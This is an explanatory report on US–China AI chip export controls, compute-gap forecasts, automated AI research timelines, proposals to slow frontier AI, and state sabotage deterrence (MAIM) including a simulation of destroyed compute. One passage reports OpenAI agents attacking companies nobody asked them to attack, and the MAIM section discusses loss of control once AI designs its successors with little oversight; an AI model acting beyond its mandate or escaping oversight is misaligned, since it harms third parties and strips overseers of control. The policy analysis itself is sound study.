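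China has also retaliated with export controls of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. It also produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, and began restricting exports of both in 2023. In December 2024, the day after Washington announced the controls on HBM, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The rare-earth controls of October 2025 were broader and led Washington to suspend its own rule within weeks as part of a deal. Squire Patton Boggs says China agreed in the same deal to issue general licences for exports of these metals and graphite to American users. American officials have had to consider such retaliation ever since, and Rhodium Group expects fear of it to keep the administration from fully committing to tight controls.

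### Do controls hold China back or make it self-reliant?

Anthropic and many of the security specialists who favour tight controls argue that the controls hold China back wherever the US government enforces them. Chinese developers are short of chips, Huawei cannot fill its orders, and Moonshot expects longer gaps between its models if it loses its rented chips. They say Chinese models are only months behind because over half of China's compute came through gaps in the controls that the US government could have closed earlier.

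Huang says American policy has "already largely backfired". Every chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China is a potential order for Huawei, and the revenue pays for better chips. Programmers who used to write for Nvidia's software now write for Huawei's. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so they could adapt it to Ascend chips, and did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Huang's supporters add that the United States loses leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold chips that China no longer buys.

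Those who favour controls reply that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. The national chip fund dates from 2014, a 2015 industrial plan set targets for self-sufficiency, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing imposed a condition that blocked the purchases. They also note that Huawei's output is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory rather than by demand, so more orders will not lead to more chips until Chinese companies can make more of that memory. American controls on chipmaking tools slow that down.

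This reply is convincing about the Chinese government's aims but less so about those of Chinese companies, which kept buying from Nvidia as long as they could. Nvidia therefore still had two thirds of the market in 2024. The companies' preference for better chips was an obstacle to the government's plan, and American controls helped remove that obstacle. A manager at Alibaba who chose Huawei in 2021 would have accepted a worse product for the sake of national policy. By 2026 the same choice was safer for the business, because the US government had reversed its position on the H20 twice in four months.

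The argument about leverage is weaker, because a threat to stop selling chips works only if the United States is prepared to stop, which would mean imposing the controls that Huang opposes. China got results from rare earths because it had announced real restrictions, not because American companies depended on its mines. Chinese dependence on Nvidia could still be useful in a crisis, but only if the United States kept the threat in reserve and China did not find other suppliers first.

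Huang's supporters argue more convincingly that some chips will always get through the controls, because chips are small and valuable and have buyers and middlemen in many countries. They say a government defending its controls should therefore count the results it can achieve, including the income Huawei gains, rather than those of a perfectly enforced rule. But most of the rented chips were used legally, without smuggling, and Washington could have restricted that use in 2023.

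Much of the disagreement is about timing, on which both sides could be right. Controls hurt China most in the first years, when it has nothing to replace the missing chips. If they do speed up Chinese production, the benefit to China comes later, perhaps around 2030. According to Rhodium Group, the underlying question is whether fully automated AI research would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. A government that expects a decisive advantage within a year or two should accept a stronger Huawei in 2030 in exchange for a larger lead now, but that trade looks much worse if the effects are gradual.

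The simplest way to test the two accounts would be to compare AI chips with industries that the United States has not restricted, such as ordinary chips for cars and appliances. If China's domestic share rose as fast in ordinary chips as in AI chips, its own industrial policy would explain most of the change. If the share rose much faster in AI chips after each American restriction, Huang's account would gain support. The worldwide AI boom complicates this comparison, because it would have drawn money into Chinese AI chips even without the restrictions.

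Relaxing the controls is another way to test Huang's view. If he is right, Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips again should do so, and Huawei's orders should fall. Sales of the H200 should have tested this, but the two governments' conditions made that impossible. Washington could run a proper test by dropping the requirement that buyers use the chips inside China. If Beijing still stopped the purchases, that would be strong evidence that selling chips can no longer keep China dependent, though Huang could argue that the offer came four years too late.

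The November 2026 rule tests the opposite case, because it could remove a large supply of compute within a few months. Chinese developers would then need more domestic chips, which Huawei could provide only with more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The key figure is therefore the Chinese manufacturer CXMT's HBM output in 2027 and 2028. Output well above analysts' pre-rule forecasts would suggest that pressure speeds up self-reliance. If output stays near those forecasts while Chinese developers run short of compute, the controls are depriving China of computing power that it cannot yet replace.

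## Forecasts of what tighter controls would change

Strict enforcement of American controls could give the US 12 times as much compute as China in 2027, instead of 6 times, according to scenarios that Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026. If compute triples every year, that doubling equals seven to eight months of growth. How much those months matter depends on how fast AI is about to improve, which forecasters have found hard to predict.

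### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, a transactional policy, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences to sell Nvidia's H200 in China. Rhodium gives two results for 2030 in each scenario, because nobody knows how quickly China will expand its own chip production.

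| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The gap reaches 7 times even under the transactional policy, probably because Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless the government stops smuggling and unregulated renting.

In the 2030 forecasts, China has 20% as much compute as the United States under the transactional policy, or 33% if its domestic production is strong. Under strict enforcement, those figures fall to about 6% and 20%. Strict enforcement therefore lowers China's relative compute by 13 or 14 percentage points, and strong domestic production raises it by about the same amount, so American policy and Chinese manufacturing matter about equally.

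The benefit of strict enforcement also depends on whether controls make China self-reliant. If strict enforcement causes Chinese production to take off, the gap in 2030 is fivefold, the same as under a transactional policy with weak Chinese production. The United States would have gained nothing by that date, though its lead would have been larger in the years before.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

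### What H200 sales would add

In December 2025, when the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated their effect. It assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million of the chips in 2026, which would provide about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced that year. On that assumption, China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

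This is plausible as arithmetic. The sales would come to about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's output in 2026 and slightly more than everything Chinese organisations could use by ChinaTalk's count. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* finds an even larger effect. If Nvidia sold as many H200s as the rules allowed, China's processing power would be over 250% higher in 2026 than IAPS otherwise expected.

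The licensed H200 sales to China have not happened, because the two governments set conditions that no buyer could meet. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped selling AI chips to China, according to a Verge report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Withdrawing the H200 licences would therefore not reduce China's current supply of chips.

Most of the effect of strict enforcement would have to come from cutting off rented and smuggled chips, which made up 52% of China's compute in ChinaTalk's count. Without them, China would have 48% of its present total, and the American lead would be about 2.1 times as large (1 ÷ 0.48), close to Rhodium's doubling. Smuggled chips already in China would keep working, but they would soon be a small part of the total.

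### From ratios to time

The formula that gives China's present lag, log *k* ÷ log *g*, also turns these ratios into time. As an illustration, suppose that compute triples each year, slightly slower than its recent growth, so that *g* is 3:

- A 6-fold gap is log 6 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.6 years.
- A 12-fold gap is log 12 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.3 years.
- Doubling any gap adds log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

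Rhodium's results for 2030 range from a lag of 1 year for a 3-fold compute gap to 2.6 years for a 17-fold gap. The same gap amounts to a shorter lag when compute grows faster. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, doubling the gap adds just under six months to the lag.

A follower's lag in capability can be shorter than its lag in compute, because better methods let it manage with fewer chips. If compute grows threefold a year and methods also improve threefold, effective compute grows ninefold a year. The lag from a 6-fold compute gap then shrinks to about ten months, and the lag from a 12-fold gap to about fourteen, so doubling the gap adds less than four months. This calculation leaves out what followers can learn from the leader's models.

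How chips are divided among companies also matters, because a model comes from one company's chips, not a whole country's. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. The group's *Why America Wins* explains why the scenario put China only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5% to 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China nearly makes up the difference by gathering two thirds of its chips into one national project, which Beijing has shown no sign of doing.

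Forecasts of how far China's models would lag differ more than estimates of the compute gap do. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a lag of up to nine months, hardly more than the four to eight months that testers measured in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) forecasts a lag of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States closes the gaps in its controls and stops distillation, and near parity if it does neither. It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America 11 times China's compute, close to Rhodium's estimate of 12 times.

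A 12-fold gap would produce a lead in the lower half of Anthropic's range if Chinese developers could copy very little. For the upper half, being ahead would have to help US developers get further ahead. Anthropic, like CNAS, argues that it would, because more chips allow more experiments. This hasn't happened much so far, which Anthropic attributes to China's use of distillation and of smuggled and rented chips.

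### Whether a short lead could be decisive

A lead of several months would matter far more if AI began to do most of AI research. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival when its models become able to replace its researchers, and its research then speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the American company will have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. With a speed-up of 1.7 times, it would have made about ten months' worth. People who disagree about how much a lead matters mostly disagree about how large that speed-up would be and how long it would last.

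In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

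Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. They projected this forward in several ways. A simple extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September 2027, their own model adjusted to fit METR's figure gave February 2027, and the reported gains in researchers' productivity gave mid-2028.

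Several of these methods rely on the same estimate for one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3, the forecast dates move later. But the forecast doesn't depend on the speed-up growing much further before 2027, because extrapolating without any further acceleration gives roughly the same year.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a gradual view in which chips and the physical world hold AI back. AI progress needs compute, and more compute needs factories, which take years to build and must satisfy regulators. On this view, AI would automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, use the proceeds to improve a little, and repeat this over decades. Rhodium notes that laboratories have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently, and treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum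 with no single threshold.

Those who expect a fast change reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. Astral Codex Ten attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to better methods. If compute stayed constant and methods improved ten times as fast, overall progress would still be about five times as fast. But finding better methods also takes chips, so many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them.

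If chips do limit automated research, a lead in compute becomes more valuable and a lead of a few months in methods less so. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so doubling the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's would multiply its relative research speed by only about 1.4.

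Theft could cancel a lead in methods or models. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. China would still have fewer chips than the US to run copies on. A country has to turn better models into weapons, factories or medicines before they change the balance of power, and that takes time even if research is automated.

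### Slowing at home and slowing China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to use part of its lead to make AI safer. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down, so he proposed widening the lead with export controls. A country two years ahead might then spend six months of that time on safety, though he admitted the plan might be futile.

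In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that by September 2026 the need to pace frontier AI had become urgent, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each laboratory, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with China. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

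In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added a proposal for legal limits on full recursive self-improvement while "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

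Rhodium argues that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need a speed limit and powerful enough to decide the contest, America can accept the limit only if China is slowed too. A single wait of 60 to 90 days under such a limit would fit within America's current lead. But the wait would recur with every new frontier model, while doubling the compute gap would add a few months to the capability lead only once. To keep its lead for long, America would also need faster research between waits.

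Parrack thinks America already has enough of a lead to slow down. If an American laboratory's research is 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's, it could slow to about half speed and still keep up. Parrack would limit only research, so companies could keep deploying AI. If America has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each spends half a unit on research, America has 8.5 left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Pacing might not slow research much, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release. This makes Amodei's condition easier to meet but doesn't remove it, because the argument depends on keeping the lead in compute. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and America couldn't.

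Another objection is that slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If most of it does, American companies could release new capabilities more slowly and keep their lead without tighter controls. The essay presents this as speculation. The idea fits the record of Chinese developers as followers, but the effect would weaken if American companies slowed so much that Chinese developers had nothing left to follow.

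Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that any American slowdown helps China win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The last question raises a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which needs Beijing's cooperation on safety while denying it chips. *Qiushi* has already blamed export controls for the loss of trust.

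In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A limit on everyone's speed can protect the company in front. That is a good reason for governments to set the limit, though it does little to show that no limit is needed.

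### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of compute have been wrong mainly about what governments would do. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips. The ratio would fall below 4 if it allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip made for China. The administration refused to allow the B30A, but smuggling continued on a large scale, so neither scenario occurred. Rhodium's estimate of 12 times also assumes effective enforcement.

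Forecasts of Chinese production have tended to be too low. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei to make 1 million AI chips in 2026 and called 2 million a very aggressive assumption. SemiAnalysis's forecast was lower still. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, half of them new Huawei chips that don't use HBM. If Chinese production in 2030 exceeds forecasts in the same way, the result of strict enforcement could fall from 17 times towards 5 times.

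Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* described a fast case, and when it was published the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, already expected events to take until 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By November, however, the research speed-up they inferred from METR's estimate was five months ahead of the scenario.

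Kokotajlo's own dates moved repeatedly during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model then put the chance of the speed-up they inferred less than three months later at under 4%. The new forecast puts a harder milestone, replacing the researchers as well, in 2027. Kokotajlo's expectations moved by about two years in one year, roughly three times what doubling the compute gap would add to China's lag in compute.

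## The argument for deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Tighter export controls might add several months to China's lag, but they would not stop a project that already has its chips. Some strategists therefore propose threatening to sabotage such projects. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states can deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could expect to survive a nuclear war it started.

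The United States imposes export controls on China, but each country would threaten the other with sabotage. American companies have most of the world's AI compute and the best models, so they would probably come close to superintelligence first. China would then be making the threat, and the United States would have to decide whether to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and to cooperate in keeping the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

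### Why a rival would intervene

The argument starts from the danger that one state's superintelligence would pose to every other state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond to them. Some might make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. They think the speed of development would matter more than any particular weapon, because by the time rivals had countered one, the leader would have fielded the next. This would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could successfully resist it. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure anyone. Russia, for example, would not stake its survival on an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

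A project could also threaten other countries if its developers lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja think loss of control is most likely once AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight, and they expect that even the developer's allies would be alarmed at that point. Other states therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and the developer has reason to fear it too. A government that races because it believes superintelligence could defeat a superpower must also believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence could defeat its own country.

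Hendrycks and colleagues then argue that AI projects are much easier to disrupt than to defend. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that putting them underground would be very difficult. Most companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state, and the chips come from a few suppliers. The defender has to protect everything, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Good protection also takes money and time that a developer in a close race would rather spend on research.

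Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act if they have the motive and the means. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt their adversaries' technology. A leader could therefore order sabotage without first adopting a new theory of superintelligence. The argument depends on what governments believe, so the first claim in IAPS's restatement is about what China will expect. If Beijing expected an American superintelligence to leave it defenceless, it would have a reason to intervene even if that expectation was wrong. It might still hold back if it did not understand how important the project was, did not know the project existed or thought it could win the race itself. The size of the data centres makes secrecy unlikely, but in a close race both sides might think they could win.

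The last step is that the expectation of sabotage restrains everyone. A government has little reason to pay for a project that it expects a rival to disable before completion. It can still develop AI for medicine, industry and ordinary military uses, because the threat applies only to a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the result will be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

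Hendrycks and Khoja also see benefits if the threat fails to deter. A state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it also rejected talks and inspections, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. If rivals tied the threat to the riskiest methods of development, it would also make those methods less attractive than safer ones.

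### The escalation ladder

An "escalation ladder" is a series of increasingly serious hostile acts. In MAIM, the lowest rung is espionage, which lets a state learn how far its rival has got. The second is covert sabotage, meant to look like an accident or a technical fault. The third is a cyberattack that the target recognises as hostile, and the fourth is a physical attack on data centres or the facilities that support them. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI.

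Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want states to get better at disrupting AI projects by cyberattack so that leaders never have to consider missiles. But the possibility of a strike still reinforces the threat of milder sabotage, because a developer that made its computers very secure against hackers and insiders would still have to consider that its rival knows where its data centres are and could attack them.

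Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower rungs partly to communicate. Each step would show that a state was growing more worried and was willing to go further, giving the other side a chance to stop. Covert sabotage does this poorly, because a developer who thinks a chip failed by itself gets no warning. It can delay the developer, but the warning has to come from open acts or private messages between governments.

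### A prediction and a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and that the prospect of sabotage will restrain them all. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, with no treaty or announcement needed. The paper also advises governments to accept this situation and make it more stable. A reader can accept either the prediction or the advice without the other. A diplomat might think that China would attack an American project, and therefore want to prevent the conditions that would lead it to do so. Another might welcome a balance of threats but doubt that either government takes superintelligence seriously enough to create one.

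RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the prediction. It models the contest between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, even though both would gain from cooperating. The table illustrates such a game with invented numbers. The first number in each pair is the American result.

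| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is the better choice either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. In RAND's model, too, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

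In a game played once, each side sabotages its rival whatever the rival does. This supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other, but not that the threat of sabotage will deter them from racing, because a state that holds back is attacked anyway. Deterrence requires a conditional threat, in which a state attacks if its rival races and leaves it alone otherwise.

Repeating the game makes such a threat possible, and RAND's later models include repetition. Suppose each side cooperates until the other sabotages it, then sabotages in every later round. With the numbers above, a state that sabotages first gains 1 point immediately (4 − 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (3 − 2). If it values each round at δ times the one before, the later losses add up to δ ÷ (1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is 0.5 or more. Cooperation can therefore last if both sides value the next round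 at least half as much as the present one.

A breakthrough that would end the contest weakens this incentive, because the winner would not have to fear later punishment. RAND also models "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. In MAIM, rivals would have to act before the breakthrough, so they would need to know when it is near.

### What would make the threat stable

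Most of the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues is meant to make the threat conditional and predictable. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that none of them mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want large data centres built far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their nuclear missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

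Mutual transparency would help a state tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of what a data centre is doing. A state that could inspect its rival's work would rely less on guesses from espionage and would be less likely to attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that governments will not accept such inspections without a strong reason. They think the danger of sabotage could provide one, and that threats could therefore lead to agreements each side can enforce.

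The threat also needs a red line, a point beyond which a state can expect sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a red line because it is too vague. They propose fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems develop the next generation without human researchers, whereas today AI only helps those researchers. Amodei wants legal limits at roughly the same stage. The AI Futures Project expects AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, so governments may have little time to agree on where assistance ends and full automation begins.

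Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Governments could start with a deliberately vague line and make it clearer through regular talks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. A government that followed this advice would deliberately leave its most valuable technology partly exposed. Under their theory, rivals that could no longer stop a project by sabotage might consider something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its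 best models.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

That advice has a precedent in nuclear strategy. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, because a country that could block its enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first. Each side accepted that it would remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that states must deliberately maintain deterrence, even when it arises without a plan.

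MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation and so requires each side to have weapons that would survive a first strike and to know who fired. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before any attack, when it sees the project as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM therefore does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage can deter a government whoever might carry it out.

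Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard of success for MAIM. Mutual assured destruction has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, but they argue that MAIM would need to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. They describe the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid and say the case for MAIM depends on the features of AI. If they are right, differences from the Cold War do not by themselves refute the proposal, but the long record of nuclear deterrence is also little evidence that MAIM would work.

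### Force as the last resort of an international ban

The AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different case for attacking data centres in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023. He believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone will die. He therefore called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large chip clusters, track sales of new chips, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as methods improved.

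Countries would use force as a last resort to uphold the ban. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". He thought they should fear a breach of the ban more than a war between states, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

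Yudkowsky's ban would apply equally to Chinese and American data centres, and he did not want anyone to present it as a conflict between national interests. It needs an agreement among the major powers first, while MAIM is supposed to work without one. The ban would also take effect much earlier, at large training runs, whereas MAIM would let developers continue until they came close to fully automated research. The two proposals could still converge. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would not trust a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and Yudkowsky meant airstrikes to solve that problem.

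### American planning to stop China

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, raised a third proposal, for what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026). Wilkins (2026) summed up the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens" in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, published in the online magazine Futurism.

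Stokes's actual recommendations are more cautious. He makes nine, and two of them concern a Chinese lead. One is to run a scenario exercise in which officials work out at what point, and by what means, the United States might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The remaining seven are:

- balancing near-term and long-term investments in AI;
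- making sure that American resources and technology do not help China's AI development;
- opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, with AGI on the agenda;
- tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems;
- limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure;
- offering other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without unnecessary limits on their own choices;
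- creating programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

None of the nine is to attack China, but the military option reported in the press does come from Stokes. He writes that conventional weapons could destroy data centres, and that the government should examine diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military ways to stop China. The military options include a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to meet an imminent threat. He also says that bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries have never crossed. An article on the French technology site Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event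 a week after publication, he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

Stokes makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive, although Wilkins also wrote that he assumes it is inevitable. Stokes considers what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed. American companies are ahead at present, so China would get close to AGI first only after a surprise breakthrough. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

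Stokes's case for intervention rests on a weaker premise than MAIM does. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to find valuable uses for the technology and make them cheaper than the alternatives. If that took years, the United States could respond in other ways, including by copying what China had built, and would have much less reason to risk a war. He also warns that AGI might arrive gradually, with no moment that anyone could observe. An exercise might therefore show that American leaders could not tell when to act.

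His plan is also one-sided, since it would stop China from getting AGI first but would not restrain an American project. A secret scenario exercise would not deter China. If Chinese leaders learned of it, they might take it as a warning, or as a reason to disperse and protect their data centres before the United States had decided anything.

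## A simulation of how long destroyed compute would delay a rival

MAIM can deter a government only if sabotage would set its AI project back a long way. The simulation *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) estimates that even extensive physical attacks on chips and chip factories, which are high on the escalation ladder, would delay a determined rival by roughly one to five years. Its author concludes that threatening such attacks could not hold off superintelligence indefinitely.

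Oscar Delaney, an associate researcher at IAPS, mentored the project, and Adam Khoja, Hendrycks's co-author, commented on it. The author thinks that cyberattacks or the threat of economic collapse might still deter governments. Nobody has yet estimated how long those milder measures would delay a rival.

### How the simulation works

The simulation starts with a target amount of effective compute, enough to train a particular kind of AI. The targets come from the AI Futures Project's milestones, such as the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. The attacker tries to delay the point at which the defender trains a model with that much compute for as long as possible.

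The author then forecast how much compute each country would have. The growth rate comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by Romeo Dean, in which the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute grows about 3.4-fold. The author used Epoch AI's data on large clusters to estimate roughly how each country's chips are spread among sites. For China's share of the world total, the author started from ChinaTalk's count of about 14% and lowered it to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming the United States would by then have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access.

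The simulation takes software progress from another AI Futures Project model, in which more compute leads to better methods. Losing chips therefore reduces a country's effective compute both directly and by slowing improvements in its methods.

To simulate an attack, the author removed chips from the forecast, ran it again and measured how much later the country reached the target. Some runs remove only existing chips, while others also remove chip factories. The attacker may strike once or keep destroying new data centres as they open. The defender may leave its surviving chips where they are or give most of them to one developer.

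### Why new chips soon make up for lost ones

A calculation much cruder than the simulation shows why a single attack achieves so little. Suppose a country has 1 unit of compute and triples it every year, so that after *t* years it would have 3^*t* units. An attack destroys 90% of its chips once, but all the new chips arrive as planned. After *t* years the country has 3^*t* − 0.9 units. Without the attack, it would have had that much compute at time ln(3^*t* − 0.9) ÷ ln 3, so the attack has put it behind schedule by

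delay = *t* − ln(3^*t* − 0.9) ÷ ln 3 years.

On the day of the attack the delay is 2.1 years. One year later the country has 2.1 units instead of 3 and is about four months behind. After two years it has 8.1 units instead of 9 and is five weeks behind. The attack still leaves it 0.9 units short, but that is now only a tenth of what it would have had.

If the attacker also destroys 90% of all new supply, the country has a tenth of its planned compute at every date. Its compute still triples each year, so it reaches each planned level 2.1 years late (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) for as long as the attacks continue.

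The formula counts only the chips a country has at a given moment, so it somewhat understates the harm to research by leaving out the experiments the country could not run during the shortage. If progress depends on all the compute a country has ever used, the delay from a single attack peaks around a year after the attack, at about four and a half months, and a year later it is still nearly three months.

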